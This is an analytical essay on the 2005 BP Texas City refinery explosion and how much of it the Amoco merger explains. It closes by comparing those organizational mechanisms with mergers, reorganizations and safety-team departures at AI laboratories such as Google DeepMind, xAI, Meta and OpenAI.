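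California has gone further than the federal government. Since 2017, its process safety rule for refineries has required an assessment before a refinery reduces staffing levels or substantially increases employees' responsibilities. A maintenance budget cut that affected neither would probably not trigger the rule. Contra Costa County, which has its own industrial safety ordinance, was still distributing the 1998 Chemical Manufacturers Association guide to companies in July 2024.

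Britain's strictest requirement for reviewing organizational changes in 2003 applied to nuclear sites. Every nuclear license required the operator to control changes to its structure or resources that might affect safety. For the most significant changes, the operator had to show in writing that risks would stay under control during and after the change, and get HSE's agreement before going ahead. The general guide names no outside body that can refuse a change. Large onshore chemical sites and refineries had a looser duty to review their safety reports, and revise them if necessary, when an organizational change could significantly affect the control of major accidents.

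All of these rules depend on inspectors who understand process safety, and the United States had very few before the explosion. Federal OSHA carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries between 1995 and March 2005, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties from the Texas City refinery. An OSHA official said that the country's only fully trained and experienced team was in one Houston office and had three or four inspectors. In Britain, HSE's specialists spent between 80 and 150 days a year inspecting each refinery. If OSHA had required reviews of organizational change in 1999, it would have had few people who could judge their quality.

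### Why a review can fail

A 2002 survey by Keen, West and Mannan found that only 44 percent of American chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their management-of-change programs. The CSB used the figure to argue for a rule. The figure probably overstates good practice, because it includes companies whose programs covered organizational change whether or not anyone used them. Texas City would have counted among the 44 percent, since its procedure covered staffing and organization.

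Reviews can also become paperwork. The Telos consultants warned in January 2005 that Texas City was at high risk of a "check the box" mentality, in which people completed the form and then forgot the hazard. In one safety review of the isomerization unit's relief system, reviewers concluded that the splitter tower could not credibly overfill because it had a level gauge and an alarm. But nobody then classed those instruments as critical to safety, and the CSB found no record of maintenance work on the gauge in the five years before the explosion.

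More reviews would have added work for the refinery's small process safety group, which already oversaw all the other changes. HSE recommends matching the effort to the hazard, with a quick check for a small change and a full assessment for a merger. This works only if reviewers do the quick check honestly. The Chemical Manufacturers Association advised companies to involve their lawyers before completing a written assessment. This is normal caution in the United States, but it could make reviewers reluctant to put their most serious concerns in writing.

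BP did review one staffing change at Texas City that mattered on 23 March 2005. It carried out a management-of-change analysis before giving board operators additional duties, but did not properly implement the findings. Earlier reviews had also correctly recommended a second board operator for splitter startups, but BP never added one, so the operator was alone that day. Requiring reviews would have made little difference to this failure without a further rule that a change cannot begin, or must stop, until managers have acted on the findings.

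There is little evidence that reviewing organizational changes prevents accidents. The CSB supported its conclusion with industry guidelines and a similar accident described by Trevor Kletz. In that accident, a distillation tower overfilled into a flare system, which released liquid and caused a fire. Instrument repairs were incomplete, and the operators were tired and did not know the process well enough. Kletz blamed cutbacks, retirements and reorganizations, and recommended that competent people approve organizational changes just as they approve changes to equipment. His case and the one at Hickson & Welch show how a reorganization can lead to an accident, but neither is an example of a review preventing one.

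HSE acknowledged in its 2003 guide that companies lacked robust, generally accepted methods for this kind of review. A better test of such reviews would compare similar plants before and after a rule like California's took effect. Major accidents are too rare to use for this comparison, so researchers would have to count leaks, overdue repairs and startups outside safe limits.

The CSB's claim that reviews would have made the explosion less likely is still reasonable, because it is modest and the control board is a concrete example. The claim is weaker for the condition of the equipment. A review compares the plant after a change with the plant before it, and Texas City was already in poor condition in 1998 after years of falling maintenance spending under Amoco. Reviewers who took that year as their standard could have approved a plan that only kept the refinery as it was. HSE's guide partly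 addresses this problem by advising reviewers to check past accidents, maintenance records and working hours for signs of strain in the existing organization. At Texas City, those records would have included the vapor cloud that escaped from the same blowdown system in 1994.

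## How much of the explosion the merger explains

A safety review in 1999 could have caught only the risks BP was adding. Much of what failed on 23 March 2005 was already there when BP took over the refinery, and some of BP's older businesses had similar weaknesses. The merger probably made an explosion at Texas City more likely, because BP used it to cut costs quickly and broke up Amoco's central process safety group. But the way BP managed its plants probably mattered more than the acquisition itself.

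### The CSB's case

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) did not include the merger in its final list of root causes. The list begins with BP's board of directors, which did not oversee the company's safety culture or its programs for preventing major accidents. Senior executives rewarded personal safety, cut budgets, and did not make sure that anyone evaluated major organizational changes for safety. The refinery's managers did not enforce current procedures or encourage people to report bad news. They also did not install a flare or an automatic shutdown, or give operators experienced support during startups. The CSB classed the poor maintenance program, the skipped startup review, and the rules on trailers and vehicles as contributing causes.

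The merger matters because it was the largest of the changes that nobody evaluated. The CSB also argued that the refinery lost a safety system through the merger, since BP replaced the centralized systems of Amoco and ARCO with a decentralized one and lost its focus on process safety. It cited Jack Philley, a process safety specialist who wrote in 2002 that downsizing and reorganization can push a company toward the minimum that the rules require, with less monitoring and auditing. Philley was writing about mergers in general, so his argument makes the CSB's account plausible but is not evidence about Texas City.

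The CSB wrote that cost cutting and a failure to invest "in the 1990s by Amoco and then BP" had left the refinery vulnerable. In its view, the merger made a bad situation worse, so the merger's share of the blame depends on how bad conditions at the refinery already were in 1998.

The share of the explosion risk that the merger explains depends on how high the risk already was under Amoco. As an invented example, suppose the merger raised the refinery's yearly chance of a catastrophic explosion to 3 percent. The merger would account for two-thirds of that risk if the chance under Amoco was 1 percent, but only one-third if it was 2 percent. Nobody has measured the chance before or after the merger, and the CSB's phrase "greatly increased" is compatible with both examples.

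### BP's reply

BP changed its account of the accident several times in two years. It published the interim version of its *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) on 17 May 2005, eight weeks after the explosion. The investigators wrote that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed the startup procedure, although it was out of date, or if someone had intervened earlier. They also faulted supervisors for being absent at key stages and said the site had missed opportunities to connect the splitter to a flare.

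When BP released the interim findings, it named failures by workers and supervisors as the root causes of the explosion. About a week later, a spokesman took this back, saying the company had "used the wrong language" and that nobody had yet identified the true causes, according to an article on the website of CorpWatch, a group that monitors corporations.

BP's final *Fatal Accident Investigation Report*, dated 9 December 2005, distinguishes critical factors from underlying causes. Without a critical factor, the accident would not have happened or would have done much less harm. The investigators named four: the release itself, the way the crew carried out the startup, the trailers, and the design of the blowdown stack.

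They then listed five underlying causes. One, which is close to the CSB's argument, was that many changes in a complex organization had left accountabilities unclear and communication poor, so workers were confused about their roles. In the interim report, for example, the investigators could not establish clearly who had been supervising the startup. The other four were a workplace that had lost trust and motivation, managers who had not set priorities for process safety, poor awareness of hazards, and the lack of any early warning that standards were slipping.

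Fifteen months before the CSB finished its work, BP's investigators accepted that reorganization had contributed to the accident. Their summary did not name the merger, and they could just as well have meant the creation and breakup of the South Houston complex between 2001 and 2004. They also wrote that the causes had been "many years in the making", which fits a decline that began under Amoco.

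The BP team consisted of a group executive, three people from other parts of the company and six refinery employees, three of them union members. Because it had no outside members, its admissions of fault are stronger evidence than its omission of other possible causes. The team did not mention money in any of the five underlying causes it identified. Ross Pillari, the president of BP Products North America, accepted the findings, the trade magazine EHS Today reported in *BP* (2005). The magazine later concluded in *Anatomy of a Tragedy* that BP's investigators had still emphasized workers and supervisors who departed from procedures.

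The dispute over cost cuts became public in October 2006, when the CSB released preliminary findings. Its chair, Merritt, said the cuts after the merger had harmed maintenance and infrastructure at the refinery. A BP spokesman replied that the company did not understand the basis for some of the CSB's comments, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal Probe Cites Budget Cuts for BP Plant Blast*.

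The spokesman told BBC News that BP's investigators had not identified budget decisions "as a critical factor, or immediate cause of the accident". He did not deny that budgets could be an underlying cause. The CSB had not claimed that a budget decision was the immediate cause, and BP's definition of a critical factor had led its team to look at the unit and the people around it.

He also said that maintenance spending at Texas City had risen 40 percent in five years and was above the industry average per barrel. The CSB's evidence largely rebuts this point, since a plant that repairs equipment only after it breaks can spend more than its competitors and still be in worse condition. BP's own analysts had found in 2002 that spending increases since 2000 came mostly from over-budget emergency repairs and from new energy and environmental projects. Total maintenance spending rose another 33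 percent in 2003 and 2004, but unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures accounted for much of that increase.

After the CSB released its final report in March 2007, BP promised to consider the recommendations but repeated its "strong disagreement" with many of the findings, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007).

An internal review from the month before was less one-sided. BP executives and lawyers had assessed how accountable individual managers were, and a Texas judge ruled in April 2007 that their report was not confidential. The reviewers found four managers most accountable: the head of refining, the regional vice president, the manager responsible for the isomerization unit, and Don Parus. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), they wrote that mistakes by the unit's staff were "at the root of the explosion", and they supported BP's decision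 to dismiss six workers. But they also held management ultimately responsible for priorities, resources and clear accountabilities. They placed the chief executive of Refining and Marketing in the next tier of accountability, concluding that he should have done more to reduce the risks long before the explosion, though they did not think his conduct had contributed to its root causes.

### What BP inherited from Amoco

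The blowdown drum is the clearest example of a hazard that BP inherited with the refinery. In 1991 Amoco's refinery planners proposed eliminating stacks that vented into the open air. A year later they left the work out of the ten-year capital plan because they thought regulators were unlikely to require it. OSHA cited a similar drum at Texas City as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. In 1993 Amoco considered replacing all the blowdown stacks for $400 million, but dropped the plan because of the cost. Amoco's safety standards called for a flare or similar equipment whenever it made a major modification, but it added neither when it replaced the isomerization unit's drum in 1997.

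The CSB's timeline lists five vapor releases or fires involving the unit's relief valves and blowdown system between February 1994 and October 1998, all under Amoco. BP's record was no better. In July 2000 a fire in the stack lasted through five 12-hour shifts, and nobody investigated it. In 2002 BP chose a cheaper option than a flare.

Most of the cost cutting also took place under Amoco. BP's analysts calculated that the refinery's fixed costs fell 52 percent from 1992 to 1999, and another BP document gives a fall of 23 percent for 1999 alone. If the two figures use the same method, Amoco cut fixed costs by more than a third before the merger, which was almost three-quarters of the total reduction. BP cut much faster, though, by 23 percent in one year compared with an average of about 7.5 percent a year under Amoco.

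The table sets the two owners side by side.

| Weakness on 23 March 2005 | Under Amoco | Under BP |
|---|---|---|
| Blowdown drum open to the air | Replaced in 1997 without a flare | Chose a cheaper option than a flare in 2002 |
| Hazard reviews that missed overfilling | The 1993 review did not consider a high level in the splitter | The 2003 review ignored earlier serious incidents, as Amoco's had in 1998 |
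| One board operator for three units | Two operators covered this unit and its neighbor | Removed one in 1999 and added a third unit in 2001 |
| Poorly trained operators | 28 central trainers in 1998 | Cut to eight, with no simulators |
| Trailers close to the unit | Wrote a workbook that underestimated the danger | Had nobody on the review team who could use it |

The cuts to the board operator position and the training department are the best evidence for the merger's role, since both followed it and both affected what happened in the control room. But they might have happened without the merger. An Amoco review concluded in 1994 that the company could save a great deal by reducing staff at Texas City and Whiting to match industry benchmarks. In 1996, workers at Texas City told assessors that there were already too few people to handle a process upset.

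Some of what looks like an effect of the merger may be an effect of the low oil prices that helped to bring it about. Crude oil fell to around $12 a barrel in 1998, and companies across the industry were cutting costs and looking for partners. An independent Amoco would have been under the same pressure, but it would probably not have made a cut of this size in a single year while also dismantling its central safety organization.

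### Five refineries under one owner

The review by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel allows a rough comparison because the panel examined all five of BP's American refineries in the same year with the same methods. It also met with other companies to learn how they managed process safety. BP could correct facts in the draft but had no say over the conclusions.

The Panel found that BP's system did not ensure timely compliance with the company's own rules at any of the five refineries. The problems involved inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, electrical equipment in hazardous areas, investigations of near misses, and disks fitted beneath relief valves. The Panel also found complacency about serious risks at every site. But the refineries differed considerably in whether managers and workers trusted each other and could talk openly about safety.

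| Refinery | Came to BP | The Panel's view of trust and communication in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | With ARCO, 2000 | Very positive |
| Carson | With ARCO, 2000 | Generally positive |
| Texas City | With Amoco, 1998 | Not established, but improving |
| Whiting | With Amoco, 1998 | Not established, but improving |
| Toledo | Before both mergers | Not established |

The Panel's findings at other refineries suggest that takeovers by BP were not what damaged safety culture. Toledo, which BP already owned before the merger, was the only weak refinery where the Panel noted no improvement, and its survey answers were worse than Texas City's. Cherry Point, which BP had taken over, had the best safety culture.

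The comparison is imperfect. Toledo did not change owners, but it belonged to the company that set the 25 percent cost target in 1999, so it was exposed to some of the merger's effects. The two ARCO refineries joined BP in 2000, after Texas City had made most of its cost cuts. Cherry Point opened in 1971 and is much younger than the others, which could make it safer and easier to run.

The Whiting refinery is the closest comparison. Amoco had owned both refineries, BP acquired them on the same day, and the same Amoco staffing review covered both. Whiting's operators gave better answers than Texas City's, and Whiting did not have an accident like the March 2005 explosion. The merger was therefore not enough on its own to cause a disaster. Texas City also had the South Houston complex and twice as many plant managers as Whiting in six years, though BP was responsible for those differences too.

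The Panel's findings on budgets were more cautious than the CSB's. The Panel could not conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects for cost reasons, but it found that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety and that the refining business had no high-ranking executive dedicated to process safety. Unlike the CSB, the Panel was not trying to trace particular cuts to particular failures.

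### The other oil mergers

BP's merger with Amoco was the first in a series of large oil mergers. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, TotalFina took over Elf in 2000, Chevron merged with Texaco in 2001, and Conoco merged with Phillips in 2002. These four companies also promised savings, but none had a refinery accident on the scale of Texas City in the next six years.

Explosions alone are weak evidence against mergers, even though some have followed them. In September 2001, an explosion at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse, France, killed about 30 people. The plant had become part of TotalFinaElf through the merger with Elf the year before, but the court cases centered on how the plant had handled chemical waste. In December 2005, a gasoline tank at Buncefield, England, overflowed while its gauge was stuck, and the vapor exploded. Total and Chevron, both products of recent mergers, jointly owned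 the terminal, but investigators concentrated on the gauge, a failed safety switch and the way the site was run. The 1989 explosion at the Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, and the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, did not follow recent mergers.

A fair test would also count refineries that changed hands without an accident and refineries that had neither a merger nor an accident, but no such count would be large enough to settle much. Using the invented figures from earlier, a refinery with a 3 percent chance of an explosion each year has an 83 percent chance of avoiding one for six years. The chance that three such refineries would all avoid one is 58 percent. If the annual risk were 1 percent, the chance for all three would be 83 percent. The absence of explosions at Whiting, Carson and Cherry Point is therefore only weak evidence against the CSB's claim,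 and the better record of Exxon's refineries is not much stronger evidence.

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon built a centralized safety system for all its operations, and Mobil's plants came under it when the two companies merged. Amoco's refineries went from a centralized system to a looser one. If centralization affects safety, a merger can make plants safer or more dangerous depending on which company's system survives. One counterexample is the former Mobil refinery at Torrance, California, which had an explosion in 2015, fifteen years after the merger. The CSB again found serious weaknesses in how the company managed process safety.

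### Hopkins on decentralization and incentives

In *Failure to Learn* (2008), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whose ideas helped shape the CSB's report, attributed the accident mainly to BP's decentralized structure and incentive pay. On his account, process safety specialists at the refineries worked for managers whose main goals were profit and cost, goals that bonuses reinforced, and nobody senior outside that line could overrule those managers. In earlier work that the CSB cited, Hopkins had argued that an organization's culture comes from what its top managers focus on, measure and fund. If so, a campaign to change workers' attitudes will achieve little while the structure stays the same.

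This gives the merger a limited role, which was to bring BP's structure to Texas City. BP's own audits suggest the structure was a problem across the company, since they found leadership failings at 28 of 35 business units. Some of those units had probably come from Amoco or ARCO, so the figure does not completely separate BP's influence from theirs. The three incidents in 2000 at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland are clearer evidence of BP's influence, because BP had run the complex for decades.

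Hopkins's explanation has two difficulties. The first is that BP also ran Cherry Point in a decentralized way. He could reply that under decentralization each plant keeps its existing habits, which were good at Cherry Point and bad at Texas City. That may be true, and it fits what the Panel wrote about the differences between sites. But an explanation that covers both good and bad plants is hard to test, and it makes the refinery's history before the merger more important. The second difficulty is that Amoco had a central safety group but did not always take its advice. The open drum stayed in use under Amoco's centralized system, and nobody carried out the recommendations after the 1994 vapor cloud.

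Hopkins also advised the CSB during its investigation. His agreement with its conclusions should not count as a second, independent finding.

### What happened afterwards

Later events only partly support the idea that the merger was the main problem. If it was, BP's safety record should have improved with time, and the trouble should have been concentrated in the businesses BP had acquired.

In January 2007 the Panel made ten recommendations covering leadership, process safety expertise, accountability, better indicators and monitoring by the board of directors. They applied to all five refineries, whatever their origin. BP accepted them and appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had served on the Panel, as an independent expert to report on progress. The company said it wanted to become an industry leader in process safety, as the Panel had asked.

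OSHA's penalties are a harder test of whether BP changed. The $21 million fine of 2005 covered 301 violations that OSHA considered willful, and the settlement required BP to hire an expert to audit the whole refinery, according to the CSB. In October 2009 OSHA proposed another $87.4 million, then the largest fine in its history. It alleged that BP had not corrected hazards as promised in 2005, and cited hundreds of new willful violations. BP disputed this, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the hazards it had allegedly left uncorrected. By then BP had owned the refinery for more than a decade and had made specific commitments to fix it. The time needed to recover from Amoco's neglect might explain part of the delay, but it would not explain a failure to keep to an agreed schedule.

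The criminal case is less useful for judging the merger's role. BP's American refining subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act, and in March 2009 a federal judge accepted the plea and a $50 million fine. Prosecutors had to prove what the plant's owner had failed to do, so they didn't need to ask how much of the problem came from Amoco.

BP also had serious accidents outside its refineries. In March 2006 a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, spilled about 200,000 gallons of crude oil. The pipeline was in a part of the field that BP had operated since the 1970s, long before it bought ARCO, so the spill is good evidence that BP's maintenance had a weakness that did not come from a merger.

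On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico caused the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers and led to the largest marine oil spill in American history. Many writers link the accident to Texas City because BP designed the well and made several of the risky decisions. But Transocean owned and operated the rig, and Halliburton cemented the well. The presidential commission that investigated blamed all three companies and wrote that the causes reached across the industry. The accident supports the view that BP had not learned to control major hazards throughout the company, but it has no clear link to the Amoco merger.

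BP sold the Texas City refinery to Marathon Petroleum in February 2013, in a deal worth up to $2.5 billion. BP was raising money after the oil spill and reshaping its American refining business, so the sale was not an admission about the merger. It also sold Carson that year, one of the refineries the Panel had rated well, and kept Whiting. Texas City remained hazardous under Marathon, and a fire there killed a machinist in May 2023.

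The merger explains the last accident least, because BP already owned the Toledo refinery before it merged with Amoco. On 20 September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the refinery, which BP operated and owned jointly with another company. Naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline, had overflowed into equipment meant to hold gas, and it ignited while the workers were draining it. BP had known since the 2005 Texas City explosion that overfilling a vessel could be deadly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest*, issued for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, quotes a lesson from Toledo that companies need systems to spread what they learn from accidents, so as to prevent recurring failures such as the overflow of process vessels.

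## Which of these mechanisms appear when AI laboratories merge

Cost targets, leadership turnover and unheeded warnings all helped weaken the Texas City refinery, and none of them is unique to the oil industry. Andrew Hopkins argued that organizational failures look much the same across industries. AI laboratories, the companies and research groups that build large AI models, are a good place to test that argument because several have merged or reorganized since 2023.

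Safety staff at a laboratory test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. They also do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. They depend on managers for staffing, computing power and a say in whether the company releases a model.

The evidence on AI laboratories is much thinner than the evidence on Texas City, where investigators could read internal documents. It consists of public statements, leaked memos, press interviews and a lawsuit. A mechanism counts as "documented" here only if company statements or consistent reports establish it, and as "partly documented" if the evidence is anonymous, disputed or incomplete. A mechanism that public evidence does not establish is "not shown", though it may still have operated.

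### Google, xAI and Meta

On 20 April 2023 Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. The two had become rivals within Google, according to The Next Web. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the change would "significantly accelerate" its progress, and *Playing catch up in A.I.* (Alba and Love, 2023) described it as an attempt to avoid falling behind competitors. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined unit.

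xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, has been through two mergers. In March 2025 it bought X, Musk's social network, in a $33 billion exchange of shares, Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Musk ran both companies, so xAI did not pass to a stranger's management as Amoco's refineries had.

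Meta combined and then divided its own AI groups rather than merging with another laboratory. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put them all into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He appointed Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labeling company Scale AI, as chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. On 19 August Wang split the organization into four teams and reassigned many employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025).

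### OpenAI, which reorganized without merging

Much of this can happen without a merger, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an example. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

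Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. Sutskever did not attribute his departure to a dispute about safety, according to Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026), though he soon founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

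Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the risks of very capable AI had left by August 2024. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. In October 2024 it disbanded a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

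Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure the same month. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. A spokesperson denied it, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

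### Resources for safety work

BP's cost target left Texas City with fewer inspectors and trainers. The AI laboratories were spending heavily when they merged, so a shortage at one of them would more likely come from giving its safety staff too small a share of the money and computing power than from cutting costs.

In a memo announcing the new unit to staff, Hassabis promised computing power and other resources for the next generation of AI products but gave no figure for safety (Google DeepMind, 2023). Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that some skeptics saw xAI's deal with SpaceX as a way to pay for chips and electricity. More money for the whole company may or may not have helped its safety work. This evidence does not show that safety work lost resources at Google or xAI.

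This mechanism is partly documented at Meta. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quoted a memo announcing a temporary hiring pause across all the new teams, except for "business critical roles". Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider exceptions. Meta described the pause as common practice while it planned its 2026 budget, and nobody outside the company knows whether a safety researcher counted as critical. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, which drew on the New York Times, suggested that job cuts could follow. Meta did cut about 600 jobs from the organization that October, but how many of them involved safety is also unknown.

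The evidence is most specific for OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the company made a public promise and the team's leader said it was short of computing power. The case is still only partly documented, since there is no public record of how much computing power the team received.

A laboratory's safety budget can also grow while the safety work on each model shrinks. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In a hypothetical example, a laboratory with 40 safety staff that releases four models a year can spend ten person-years on each model. If it doubles the staff to 80 but releases 16 models a year, it can spend only five on each.

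A merger could have the opposite effect. If two laboratories of the original size combined and released four models a year instead of eight, their 80 safety staff could spend 20 person-years on each model. Anyone assessing a merger should therefore ask the laboratory for the amount of safety work per release. None of the companies gave this figure when they announced their changes.

### Turnover of research and safety leaders

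Turnover after a merger is best documented at xAI. Four of its 12 founders left in the almost three years before SpaceX bought the company, and six more left in the six weeks after. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, resigned about a week after the purchase. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only two founders remained by 16 March 2026.

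The departures went well beyond the founders. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left after the acquisition, and that rival laboratories hired some of them.

Musk said that a fast-growing company has to change its structure, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). In March he said that xAI had not been built right and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. Some people left for their own reasons. Several used money from the merger to start companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

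A merger can therefore cause turnover at an AI laboratory in a way that it did not at BP. Managers who left Texas City often moved to another BP refinery, where a colleague could still have phoned them. A researcher who joins or founds a competitor takes their knowledge out of the company and may have good reason not to share it.

The evidence does not show this kind of turnover at Google. In his memo, Hassabis kept senior people from both labs. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had worked at Brain, left Google within two weeks of the merger, but he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and did not blame the reorganization.

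Meta is between the two, because repeated reorganization is documented there but a loss of safety leaders is not. The August 2025 restructuring was Meta's fourth in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, although ETCentric counted three in three months. The counts probably start from different changes. Either pace is much faster than at Texas City, where the South Houston complex lasted about three years. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang's changes were expected to bring some executive departures and the closure of at least one team. According to The American Bazaar, Wang warned staff that reorganizations could be "disruptive" but argued that this one was necessary.

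OpenAI lost at least as many safety leaders as any of the merged laboratories. They included Leike, Heidecke, Heidecke's predecessor Lilian Weng, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July 2026. Infobae cautioned that people had left for many reasons, including health, new opportunities, the closure of projects and disagreements about safety. One person told Axios that the latest executive departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

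*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers also quit Anthropic, another leading laboratory, in February 2026. Neither company had merged. Frequent departures appear to be normal in this industry, so a merger can at most explain a sudden rise above the usual rate, such as the one at xAI.

### Who owns safety decisions

BP broke up Amoco's central process safety group after the merger. Google's merger instead centralized work by bringing two research organizations under one leader. In April 2024, Pichai also moved Google's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to put them closer to where the company builds its models.

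The 2023 announcement of Google DeepMind left open who would make the final decisions on safety. Hassabis wrote of building AI "safely and responsibly". Pichai said the merger would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", according to Silicon Republic's *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams* (2023). But the only new body in Hassabis's memo was a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research, and he named nobody who could hold back a model on safety grounds. Such a person may well have existed, because the memo was only a short announcement, so this evidence does not show that the merger weakened ownership of safety.

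xAI's record looks worse. Ba had been responsible for both research and safety, so one person had to weigh the two against each other. After he left, Musk published a new organization chart that did not mention a dedicated safety team, as AIChief noted in a summary of The Verge's reporting. A former employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", a remark that appears as a heading in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The same person said that the company made many decisions about releases in a group chat that included Musk and the entire staff.

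In a chat of that kind, everyone can object but no specific person is responsible for doing so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, remained a safety adviser after Ba's departure, but an adviser can only recommend. Musk publicly explained the restructuring in terms of speed. Weak ownership at xAI is only partly documented. The chart is public, but the account of how the company made decisions came from one anonymous source. Employees can also run safety tests without being on a team with "safety" in its name.

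None of Meta's four new teams was devoted to safety either. They covered advanced models, general research, products and infrastructure, and most of the company's senior AI leaders reported to Wang. He could have settled a safety dispute quickly, since the people on both sides worked for him, so the Meta case doesn't show weak ownership. How he would have settled one is unknown.

OpenAI's reporting line is public: the head of safety reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, who is responsible for research. Chen told staff that the company had bigger problems coordinating safety than ever before, and that the new structure would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because the process safety coordinator at Texas City did not know that a review applied to the splitter, and a specialist who works beside the engineers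 every day is less likely to miss something like that.

The arrangement also has the weakness that Hopkins saw at BP. A safety manager who wants to delay a model must persuade the people responsible for producing it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article on the change, focuses on the reporting structure and treats the number of departures as secondary. The reporting line is documented, but whether it has weakened safety decisions is disputed, so this mechanism is partly documented.

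The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team may partly be about words, since a team could keep its name while its members worked in separate teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeats the Financial Times account that senior members moved to existing teams that handled particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) adds the company's denial. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

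The better question is whether anyone still judges a model against all the risks together and can stop its release. At BP, nobody took over Amoco's engineering specifications when the central group was disbanded. In 2025 OpenAI consolidated safety governance in one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Agarwal. She left the following year, which makes it more important to know who took over the job.

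### What the laboratories measure and reward

The bonus formula at Texas City in 2003 and 2004 gave cost far more weight than safety. No such formula is public for the laboratories, but speed was prominent among the stated aims in all three cases. Pichai wanted to accelerate Google's progress, Wang used the word "accelerate" for Meta's pursuit of highly capable AI, and Musk said xAI had restructured to improve "speed of execution".

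A company's stated aim does not show how it judges individuals. Fortune reported that Meta had offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, typically spread over several years. The size of those offers shows how much Meta wanted to hire the researchers, but not what they had to achieve to be paid. Payments that depended on how well a model performed would resemble BP's contracts, while payments that depended only on staying would reduce turnover and might help safety.

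Two accounts hint at what xAI's leaders watched. The Financial Times reported that Musk was frustrated because users had not engaged as much as he had hoped with Grok's "companions", chat characters with personalities. A former employee who left to start an infrastructure company wrote enthusiastically of seeing a clear path to "hill climbing" (raising a score in small steps) any problem that the company could define measurably. But a danger that nobody has turned into a score would get no such attention, just as a tower filled past the range of its gauge did not affect BP's injury rate.

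The SpaceX deal may have added a financial incentive. It gave xAI's investors shares in a company that was preparing to go public, and bad news about Grok's safety could have lowered the share price. This is an inference from the terms of the deal, and there is no evidence that anyone delayed a warning or a safety test because of it.

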